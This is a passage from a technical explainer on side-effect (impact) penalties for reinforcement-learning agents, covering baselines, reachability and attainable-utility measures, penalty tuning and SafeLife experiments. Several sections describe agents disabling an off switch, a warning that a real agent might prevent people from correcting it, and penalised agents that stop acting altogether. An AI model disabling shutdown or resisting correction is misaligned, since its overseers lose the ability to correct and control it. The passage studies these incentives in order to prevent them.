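The starting state is a good enough baseline for a robot that works alone in an empty room. When other people are around, the inaction baseline is better if the designer can reward the finished result for as long as it lasts. It also gives the agent a reason to shut doors it has opened. The stepwise baseline suits tasks with one-off rewards and little need for tidying up, provided that staying still is safe. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it because it penalises the agent only once for each action and never for staying still.

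Naiff and Goel look for a compromise between the inaction and stepwise baselines. Their agent chooses a whole policy for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing for the same period. Suppose the period is ten steps and the wind would break the vase within that time if the door were left open. An agent that closes the door on its way out then receives a smaller penalty than one that leaves it open. The comparison starts again at the end of each period, so the agent has no reason to undo what it did in earlier periods. It can still undo useful work within the period, and it is not penalised for damage that happens after the period ends.

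Other recent work compares the agent's effects with those of a chosen alternative instead of inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the rate at which an action harms people compared with a reference action, which a designer can specify or take from an existing policy. For a patient with early-stage disease, the reference for surgery could be a less invasive treatment. A designer might also use a person's decisions as the reference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human, though that comparison is meant to judge the agent's performance, not the size of its effects.

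Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each kind of action its own default. The paper is about insuring AI agents that send emails, make payments and alter databases. The default for each action keeps the same intention but commits the agent to as little as possible. For sending an email it is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval. The agent pays a toll equal to

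ρ(loss if it acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the default)

where ρ is a measure of risk. If paying an invoice carries a risk of 120 and drafting the payment a risk of 5, the toll is 115. Both estimates assume that the agent then carries on with the same fixed policy, so neither depends on the agent freezing, as an inaction rollout does.

Chen's defaults avoid the problem of the driverless car, but somebody has to write one for every kind of action, and the toll depends on which default they choose. Chen requires the contract to fix the defaults in advance, because an operator who could choose after seeing the toll would pick whichever default made it smallest.

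## Choosing how to measure change

Once the designer has chosen a baseline b, they need a deviation measure d(s, b). Earlier calculations set d to 1 for a broken vase. A general measure has to cover objects the designer never thought about, and the choice of measure affects which kinds of damage the agent avoids.

### Distance between states

The crudest measure describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and takes the distance between the two lists:

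d(s, b) = ‖f(s) − f(b)‖

Here f(s) is the list for state s, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the features are the number of chairs out of place and the number of broken vases. Moving three chairs gives d = 3 and breaking a vase gives only d = 1, although anyone can put the chairs back. The designer can give vases more weight, but has to choose a weight for every feature, and changes to objects that aren't on the list still won't be counted.

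Shah and colleagues used a penalty of this kind for comparison in their simulated rooms, with the starting state as the baseline. In one room, a toy train ran along a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. One feature recorded whether the train was broken, and each position on the track had its own feature, equal to 1 when the train was there and 0 otherwise. When the train moves to a new position, two of these features change, so the distance from the baseline is √2, or about 1.41. If the robot breaks the train before it moves, the train stays where it is, so only one feature changes and the distance is 1. The penalised robot broke the train immediately.

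An inaction baseline would remove the robot's reason to stop the train, but the distance would still not show which changes the robot could reverse.

### Whether the agent can go back

Unreachability measures how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

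where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γᵣ, which is at most 1, makes a state count as less reachable the longer it takes to get there. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. The deviation measure is then

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

If γᵣ is 0.99, moving a chair that the robot could put back in five steps gives d = 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. Breaking a vase that nobody can mend gives d = 1. If γᵣ is 1, travel time no longer matters, so moving the chair gives d = 0 and only irreversible changes count.

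However, any irreversible change raises the measure to its maximum, so further damage can't increase it. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that an agent making an omelette would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Since it has to break an egg, the penalty gives it no reason to protect the kitchen.

### Counting what the agent can no longer reach

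Relative reachability addresses this by considering every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

Suppose a room contains two vases and the robot can stand in either of two places. Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all eight, since it can move about and break whatever it likes. Once it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken. With both broken, it can only move between the two positions. If γᵣ is 1 and the baseline has both vases whole, the measures compare as follows:

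| State of the vases | States the robot can reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both broken | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

If the task requires the robot to break one vase, relative reachability still gives it a reason to spare the other. But this reason weakens quickly as more vases break. In a room with more vases, breaking k of them gives a relative reachability of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so a robot that has already broken nine adds only about 0.001 by breaking a tenth.

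The measure compares states one by one, so new options can't make up for lost ones. Suppose the second vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, but the robot saves it and breaks the first. The robot can reach four states either way. Relative reachability is still 0.25, because the robot has lost the two states in which only the second vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. A penalty for losing empowerment could miss the swap, because the total number of options stays the same. Turner objects that empowerment can change abruptly with the arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look.

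Discounting lets relative reachability take repairs into account. If someone could mend a vase in 20 steps, then at γᵣ = 0.99 the states with a whole vase would keep about 82 per cent of their reachability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this covers the time a repair takes but not the reward lost in making it. A state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would bring a large negative reward.

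In a large environment, the agent may never be able to restore a state exactly. Krakovna and colleagues therefore offer a version that counts a state as partly reachable if the agent can get close to it. If δ is the distance between a target state and the nearest state the agent can reach and stay in, the undiscounted reachability is e^(−δ). A distance of 0.1 gives about 0.90. This version needs a measure of distance between states, so the designer again has to decide which differences matter.

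### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues compared these measures in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either route.

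Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, so the penalty for each move determines which one the agent takes. Agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines and scored 0 on the hidden performance measure, the same as an agent with no side-effect penalty. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to the maximum of 1 under every baseline. Moving the box to the right makes some states unreachable, but trapping it in the corner makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable.

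In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna said the box illustrates different degrees of reversibility. A box against a wall can still move in some directions, but a box in a corner can't move at all.

### Attainable utility preservation

An agent may still be able to reach a state but get less out of it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore measures how well the agent could pursue other rewards. It considers designers who give a robot the wrong reward, notice the mistake and correct it. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, correcting the reward won't restore it. The machine could have made many kinds of product, so its loss also affects many other possible goals. The designers do not know the correct reward in advance, but if the robot preserves its ability to pursue many rewards, it will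 probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which affect only the penalty. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the agent estimates the Q-value Qᵢ of the action a that it is considering and of the no-op ∅. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for arranging vases and another is for moving boxes. The robot could clear a path for the boxes by shoving some vases into a corner. Compared with doing nothing, this would lower the Q-value for arranging vases from 6 to 4 and raise the Q-value for moving boxes from 6 to 9. The changes are 2 and 3, so the penalty is 5, or an average of 2.5 per auxiliary reward. A version that counts only losses would ignore the improvement in moving boxes and give an average of 1.

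The size of a Q-value depends on the units of the reward, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale term. The agent's full reward is

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing the example's penalty of 5 by 12 gives about 0.42. Multiplying both auxiliary rewards by ten would not change this result.

Attainable utility generalises relative reachability. Suppose each state has its own auxiliary reward, which gives the agent 1 only the first time it reaches that state. The value of that reward is then the state's reachability, and averaging the losses in these values over all states gives relative reachability.

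### Why gains in ability count as change

A penalty for losses alone would not discourage the robot from gaining the ability to do more. Turner and colleagues also penalised gains because designers need to be able to switch an agent off and correct it. Suppose the agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Shutdown would leave it with low Q-values for nearly every auxiliary reward, so disabling the off switch increases its abilities compared with the baseline. If both Q-values are 1 after shutdown and 6 if the agent stays on, the average absolute change is 5, but the average loss is 0.

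Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested this in a grid where the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, while agents penalised for both gains and losses did not. But the result depends on how shutdown works, because the same difference did not appear in another test environment, where interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

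AUP penalises gains as well as losses. If a robot repairs a lift and both auxiliary Q-values rise from 6 to 9, AUP gives an average change of 3, the same as if the robot had damaged the lift and both values had fallen to 3. Many useful jobs give people or machines new options, so an agent penalised for gains may avoid those jobs or need a larger task reward to do them. Penalising gains can also encourage an agent to undo its work. With the vase on the conveyor belt, every penalty that counted both gains and losses led to offsetting under the inaction baseline, whereas some that counted only losses did not.

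The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. A Q-value is calculated as if, after its next action, the agent will do whatever best serves the auxiliary reward. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. The Q-value of doing nothing now is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling it immediately therefore adds a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. Inaction rollouts avoid this underestimate.

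### Random rewards in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, each designed around one mistake that an agent might make:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 from a hidden score if it made the mistake. They chose 30 auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. The agents learned the Q-values for these rewards over 6,000 episodes. Most of the agents then used a perfect model of the grid to plan nine steps ahead. The researchers also changed parts of AUP one at a time to find out which ones mattered:

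| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
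| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An agent that passed the off-switch test did not complete its task, because it could reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

AUP's advantage over relative reachability in this table does not show that auxiliary rewards are a better measure. The relative reachability agent used an inaction baseline and counted only losses, while the full AUP agent used a stepwise baseline and also counted gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains too. They did not test that combination, but Turner later stated the prediction without qualification.

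Krakovna and colleagues' agents with a starting-state baseline all left the off switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The penalty strength may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths and kept the best, but the table shows Turner and colleagues' agent at λ = 0.67. That agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1, but at that strength the same reward formula kept agents from finishing ordinary tasks. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the scaled penalty was λ and the net reward, 1 − λ, was negative.

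Surprisingly, five random auxiliary rewards were enough, even though they contained no information about crates, people or vases. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities to pursue different rewards are correlated. Otherwise, the researchers would probably have had to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

A simple calculation shows why just five random rewards can be enough. Suppose an action cuts the agent off from half the states it could otherwise reach. For each reward, there is an even chance that the best state is among those lost. If the agent cares about the long run, losing that state reduces how much of that reward it can achieve. The chance that the best states for all five rewards remain reachable is only 1 in 32.

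This works because each random reward gives a different number to every arrangement of the grid, including the position of the crate. In a larger world, two arrangements could differ only in specks of dust, and random rewards would depend on those too. When an agent can see only part of its surroundings, Turner and colleagues suggest using a few auxiliary rewards related to its work. For example, a factory robot could first learn to handle vases, clean and make products. The designers could then use those skills as auxiliary rewards for a new task, so that the robot would be penalised for making a mess or damaging equipment. Turner and colleagues later tested AUP in SafeLife, a much more complex environment.

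The discount factor γ also mattered. With a low γ, the auxiliary Q-values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement brought a substantial penalty. A γ very close to 1 made the Q-values harder to learn. The best setting for the crate was about 0.996.

### The ability to do future tasks

Krakovna said on AXRP that relative reachability had seemed intuitively right but somewhat ad hoc. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. If nobody would ever use the room again, a broken vase would not matter. But the next task might be to put flowers in the vase, and an agent that has broken it can't do that.

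Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, instead of penalising it for change. The additional reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β sets how much future tasks count. D(s) is 1 if the current task has finished and 1 − γ otherwise. Each future task is to reach one state, and Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that state. Krakovna and colleagues make every goal state equally likely. They argue that preserving the agent's ability to do these simple tasks also preserves its ability to do more complicated ones, since an agent that leaves two vases whole can still do a job that needs both.

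In the room with two vases, the agent can do all eight future tasks while both vases are whole, four after breaking one, and two after breaking both. If γ is close to 1 and the current task has finished, the additional reward is about β, 0.5β and 0.25β respectively.

To remove the incentive to interfere with other people, the method imagines two agents attempting each future task. One starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline. The agent receives the reward only when both have reached the goal, so

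Vᵢ(s, b) = E[γ^max(n, n′)]

where n and n′ are the numbers of steps they need. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the idle agent would need five steps to put flowers in the vase. If the actual agent needs three, it still has to wait, and the value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it needs eight, the value is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If it has broken the vase, the value is 0. The value is also 0 if the vase would have broken without the agent.

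When chance plays no part, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability from the same baseline. For the agent that needs eight steps, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.59 − 0.43 = 0.16. The reward and the penalty always add up to 0.59 for this task, so increasing one reduces the other by the same amount.

Krakovna and colleagues compared this method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. Besides the vase and box grids, they used two puzzles in which boxes stood between the agent and some coins. The agent could collect the coins faster by pushing the boxes into positions from which it could not recover them. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode:

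| Environment | No additional reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only for the vase. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent loses that reward by doing its job and has no further reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-tasks method avoided every side effect in the environments where it could run. The neural network needed less memory but left about 12 per cent of the side effects in the vase grid and 35 per cent in the largest puzzle.

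A designer who knows which tasks are likely can use that knowledge directly. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that considers the expected effort of future tasks when it chooses a plan. For example, the robot has to put block A in a red region, then B in a blue region and C in a green one. A planner that considers only the current task makes room for A by moving block F into the blue region, and later has to move F again to make room for B. The anticipatory planner moves F to a white region instead, which takes slightly more effort at first but leaves the blue region free.

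### Inferring preferences from how people left the world

All these measures can penalise changes that people would welcome. Shah and colleagues instead tried to infer what people want from the state in which they leave a room. They imagined a person, Alice, who has been using the room for some time before the robot arrives. The robot sees only the result, s₀. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · f(s), and looks for the weights θ that make s₀ most likely:

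p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that could have ended in s₀. The method assumes that Alice usually chooses the better action, and more reliably so when it is much better. The robot then adds the reward it has inferred to the one its designer gave it, using a factor to balance the two.

Suppose Alice would walk round a vase on 25 per cent of trips across the room if she did not care about it, and on 95 per cent if she did. An intact vase is then 3.8 times as likely after one trip if she cares about it, and nearly 800 times as likely after five. The state of the room is much weaker evidence of whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

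In the room with the breakable toy train, the robot learned not to break the train but formed no preference about its position on the track. It therefore left the train running, unlike the robot that penalised distance. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the method to cause interference in changing environments because it learns from the starting state. That did not happen here, but the train had been moving the whole time Alice was in the room. A one-off event that begins after the robot arrives, such as a customer eating a dish, could be a harder test.

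The method can also lead the robot to take on tasks it was not given. Another room had three apple trees and a basket holding two apples, and the designer had specified no reward. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and began to harvest them. Agents that penalised distance or lost reachability did not harvest any. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that inferring tasks in this way may be undesirable, because a robot could carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gives it.

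The robot's inference depends on what it assumes about the past. If it assumes that Alice has spent 100 steps in the room and collected only two apples, it concludes that she does not care much about apples. A long history is stronger evidence about what to avoid, because the vase has survived for longer. The robot's mistake with the distant vase, described earlier, disappeared when the robot was less certain where Alice had started. It then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she had avoided it.

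People also value things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. A robot that learns only from what people have done would not infer that they want to keep the oxygen.

The original method needs hand-written features and a model of how the environment works, and it must consider every possible history. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned features and models that work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In a physics simulator, the new algorithm could reproduce a particular skill given a single state from an expert's performance.

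### What each measure needs

Other methods let the designer specify harm directly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* compares the estimated value of an action's result with that of doing nothing, and penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses

R(a) = Y(a) − β · HR(a, a′)

where Y is the outcome of action a, such as a patient's health, and HR is its rate of harm compared with the reference action a′. Suppose surgery has an average outcome of 10 and a harm rate of 0.1, while a milder reference treatment has an outcome of 9. At β = 20, surgery scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent chooses the milder treatment. This measure doesn't penalise harmless changes, but the designer has to define the outcome that matters.

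The measures differ in how much information they need and how much the agent has to calculate:

| Measure | What the designer supplies besides the baseline | What the agent has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between states | Features and their weights | The difference in each feature |
| Unreachability | Nothing | The quickest way back to one state |
| Relative reachability | Nothing, or weights for important states | How easily it can get from any state to any other |
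| Attainable utility | Auxiliary rewards, which can be random in small grids | A Q-function for each auxiliary reward |
| Future tasks | The probability of each future task | The value of each task from the actual and baseline states |
| Inferred preferences | Features, a model of the environment and how long people have acted in it | The histories that could have led to the present state |
| Harm rate | The outcome to protect | How often the action causes harm compared with the reference |

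Relative reachability needs little information, but it quickly becomes impractical to calculate. A room with ten vases and two robot positions has 2,048 states, so reachability must be calculated for about 4.2 million pairs of states. For the same room, AUP with 30 auxiliary rewards and five actions needs about 307,000 Q-values. Each extra vase quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the number of Q-values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest calculating reachability for a representative set of states instead of all of them.

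A measure that uses no information about people's preferences also treats very different losses alike. If each object is either whole or broken, relative reachability gives the same value, 0.5, for breaking an egg and breaking an heirloom vase. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna said that a useful measure with no information about human values is probably impossible. But she thought keeping the penalty separate from the task reward might help even if both have to be learned, because people could more easily inspect what the agent has learned to avoid.

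## Setting the strength of the penalty and testing it

After choosing a baseline and a deviation measure, the designer still has to choose λ. In the vase and omelette examples, any λ between about 1.4 and 3.3 worked, but only because the examples fixed every reward and penalty in advance. In a real task, the designer has to find the workable range, if there is one.

### What λ stands for

λ is an exchange rate between reward and change. The task reward may be in points or pounds and the deviation in altered objects or lost abilities, so Lindner and colleagues note that λ has to convert one unit into the other. Turner and colleagues proved that if a designer multiplies the task reward by some factor, multiplying λ by the same factor leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. A team that raises the reward for a delivery from 10 to 100 and leaves λ at 2 has in effect cut the penalty to a tenth.

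λ can also act as the price of a constraint. Suppose a robot is laying a garden path and can make it straighter by digging up plants. It earns nothing if it digs up none, 5 for one plant, 8 for two, 9 for three and 9.5 for four. A designer who is willing to lose two plants could set a limit of two. Any λ between 1 and 3 has the same effect, because the second plant adds 3 to the reward and the third adds only 1. Mathematicians call a price that reproduces a constraint in this way a Lagrange multiplier. But the right price depends on the task. If the rewards double, the third plant adds 2, so a λ of 1.5 no longer protects it, whereas a limit of two plants still would.

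Turner and colleagues suggested a looser interpretation, in which λ expresses how far the designer thinks the task reward might be wrong. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this idea into a model. The agent starts without knowing the true reward, and at each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals it. Until that happens, the agent does best by maximising

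R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[V*(s∅) − V*(s)]

R̄ is the average of all the rewards the designer might have in mind, and s∅ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. V* is the value of a state under one of the possible rewards, and E averages over them. The weight p/(1 − p) replaces λ. It is 1/9 if the designer expects to correct the agent after ten steps on average (p = 1/10), and 1 if they expect to correct it after two (p = 1/2).

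In this model, the penalty's weight depends on how soon the designer will correct the agent. The designer's doubt about what the reward should be affects only the set of possible rewards. A designer who will never correct the agent should therefore set the weight to zero, however unsure they are, because the agent will never learn which abilities it should have preserved.

The formula also gives the agent credit for gaining abilities, which AUP penalises. This is harmless in the model because the agent can't influence when the correction arrives. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it.

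### Lowering λ until the agent acts

Designers usually find λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then reducing it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues saw this as a way to avoid deploying an overly reckless agent. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that a designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and that the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

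Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a reward of 5 and an impact of 2, or follow a reckless plan with a reward of 10 and an impact of 5. Its score is the reward minus λ times the impact:

| λ | Do nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −5 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Careful |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | Reckless |

The agent chooses the careful plan only when λ is between about 1.67 and 2.5. A designer who starts at 12 and keeps halving λ will try 6, 3 and 1.5, and will see the agent go from idle at 3 to reckless at 1.5.

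Smaller steps would solve that problem, but sometimes no safe range exists. If the careful plan has an impact of 3 instead of 2, the agent prefers the reckless plan to doing nothing as soon as λ drops below 2. At that point the careful plan still scores below zero, and the reckless plan scores higher than it at every lower λ. In general, the agent will choose the careful plan at some value of λ only if that plan brings more reward per unit of impact than the reckless one.

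Armstrong and Levinstein describe a situation in which it probably won't. People might report and discuss the mere fact that a powerful AI has done something, and this might affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Suppose this adds 10 to the impact of both plans in the table. The careful plan now brings 5/12 (about 0.42) units of reward per unit of impact, and the reckless plan brings 10/15 (about 0.67). The agent will therefore either do nothing or choose the reckless plan, so Armstrong and Levinstein preferred to exempt the intended result from the penalty.

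No penalty strength λ can correct a poor deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It can use a reaction that produces a little toxic waste or one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. With a high λ, the AI shuts the plant down, and with a lower one, it runs the plant but favours the toxic reaction. Similarly, if a measure has already reached its maximum, further damage adds no penalty at any λ.

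### Letting an algorithm find the price

A designer who can set a limit on change can let an algorithm choose the penalty's strength, as Huang and colleagues did for their walking robot's energy use. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often do this because a penalty coefficient can be hard to tune, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical way to train an agent under a constraint.

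The method can make the agent alternate between recklessness and excessive caution. λ keeps rising while the agent is over budget, so it peaks just as the agent's behaviour becomes acceptable. The penalty is then too strong, and the agent does too little until λ falls. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reduced these swings with a controller that also responds to the size of the current violation and how quickly it is changing.

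*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a more basic reason for sudden jumps. If the agent's policy is fixed and has an average cost c, the algorithm looks for the λ between 0 and some maximum that minimises

λ · (budget − c)

The answer jumps from 0 to the maximum as c crosses the budget, even when the algorithm knows the cost exactly. A common way of smoothing this jump still leaves the penalty at zero until the agent has exceeded the budget, so the paper proposes a version in which the penalty can start to rise beforehand.

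### The SafeLife environment

Researchers first tested impact penalties in small grids, each with dozens of states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living square dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can grow into a large one.

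SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Depending on the task, it earns 3 points for each cell it creates in a marked area or 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes. The grid also contains green patterns that have no effect on the reward. Many are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them on its way to something else. Some levels contain "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random.

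The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. Because the game can be chaotic, Wainwright and Eckersley run both versions for another 1,000 steps and compare the average density of green cells in each place. They then calculate how much rearranging it would take to make one pattern match the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, and creating or destroying a cell adds 1.

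Wainwright and Eckersley insist that designers use this score only for testing. A penalty for disturbing green cells would make the agent safe in SafeLife, but would not show that it could avoid side effects nobody had listed.

### AUP in SafeLife

The largest of the early tests of AUP took place in SafeLife in 2020. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary reward, learned from the agent's observations rather than written by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program recorded its views of the grid. They then trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each view into one number and reconstruct the view from it. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-function for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with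 the AUP penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used different learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. Another used AUP with a random formula in place of the autoencoder. The last paid a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table compares AUP with the unpenalised PPO agent, since both used the same algorithm, and describes how the state-distance penalty performed:

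| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | State-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower than PPO | 63% of PPO's | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About the same as PPO | About 75% of PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
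| Create cells near spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | Usually no reward |

The plain state-distance penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because nothing there changes unless the agent disturbs it, so distance from the starting state is almost the same as the hidden score. Near spawners, yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, and the agent with this penalty wandered erratically. AUP had the advantage of working in both kinds of environment, although it removed only a quarter of the side effects in one of them.

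Wainwright and Eckersley had found a trade-off between safety and performance, but the AUP agent sometimes earned more reward than the unpenalised agent. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, since neither agent had found the best possible policy.

Most of these results come from agents tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues gave the agents a new level in every episode of the first task, the default version of AUP caused 22 per cent fewer side effects than PPO and earned 19 per cent less reward. A version whose autoencoder used 16 numbers instead of one reduced side effects by about as much, with almost no loss of reward.

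With eight auxiliary rewards, the agent earned only 0.2 points per episode, compared with 30.9 with one. In the small grids, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without affecting performance on the task. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### What happens as λ rises

Turner and colleagues then varied the final value of λ on the first task. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

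| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest penalty removed almost half of the side effects and reduced the reward by less than 2 per cent. Increasing λ to 0.5 removed a further 1.2 points of side effects but reduced the reward by 18.8 points. At λ = 1, the reward had fallen by 90 per cent and side effects by 92 per cent, so the agent was mostly avoiding damage by doing less. At λ = 5, the agent had stopped moving.

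The agent with the perfect safety score was therefore useless, and a designer who looked only at side effects would have chosen it. The best compromise in the table is 0.1, but Turner and colleagues tried nothing between 0.1 and 0.5, where the reward fell most. The default setting left 28 per cent of PPO's side effects in the main comparison but 52 per cent in this one, which used fewer sets of levels. A designer should therefore repeat the measurement on several sets of levels before choosing between two nearby values.

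A good value for one task may be a bad one for another. Wainwright and Eckersley varied λ for the state-distance penalty, expressing side effects as a share of the most the agent could have caused. When the task was to create cells in a level without spawners, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21, and the agent's performance fell only from 0.48 to 0.42. But when the agent had to find its way to an exit past moving patterns, λ = 0.1 was already ruinous:

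| λ | Reached the exit | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

The penalty stopped the agent from finishing and did not protect the green patterns. This was partly because the agent had no memory and easily got caught in loops, even without a penalty.

### Adjusting λ during operation

All these agents had a fixed λ by the time they were tested. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust it while the agent is working. The designer chooses how often harm is acceptable, and the system searches for the λ that achieves this rate. At each step, it works as follows:

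1. The main model proposes several actions and gives each one a usefulness score, U. One of the actions is a safe default, such as deferring to a person.
2. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, also scores each action.
3. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. This is the AUP penalty with overseers' scores in place of Q-values.
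4. The system picks the action with the highest value of U − λ · penalty, and chooses the default if there is a tie.
5. The system observes the loss, a number from 0 for no harm to 1, and updates λ by the rule below.

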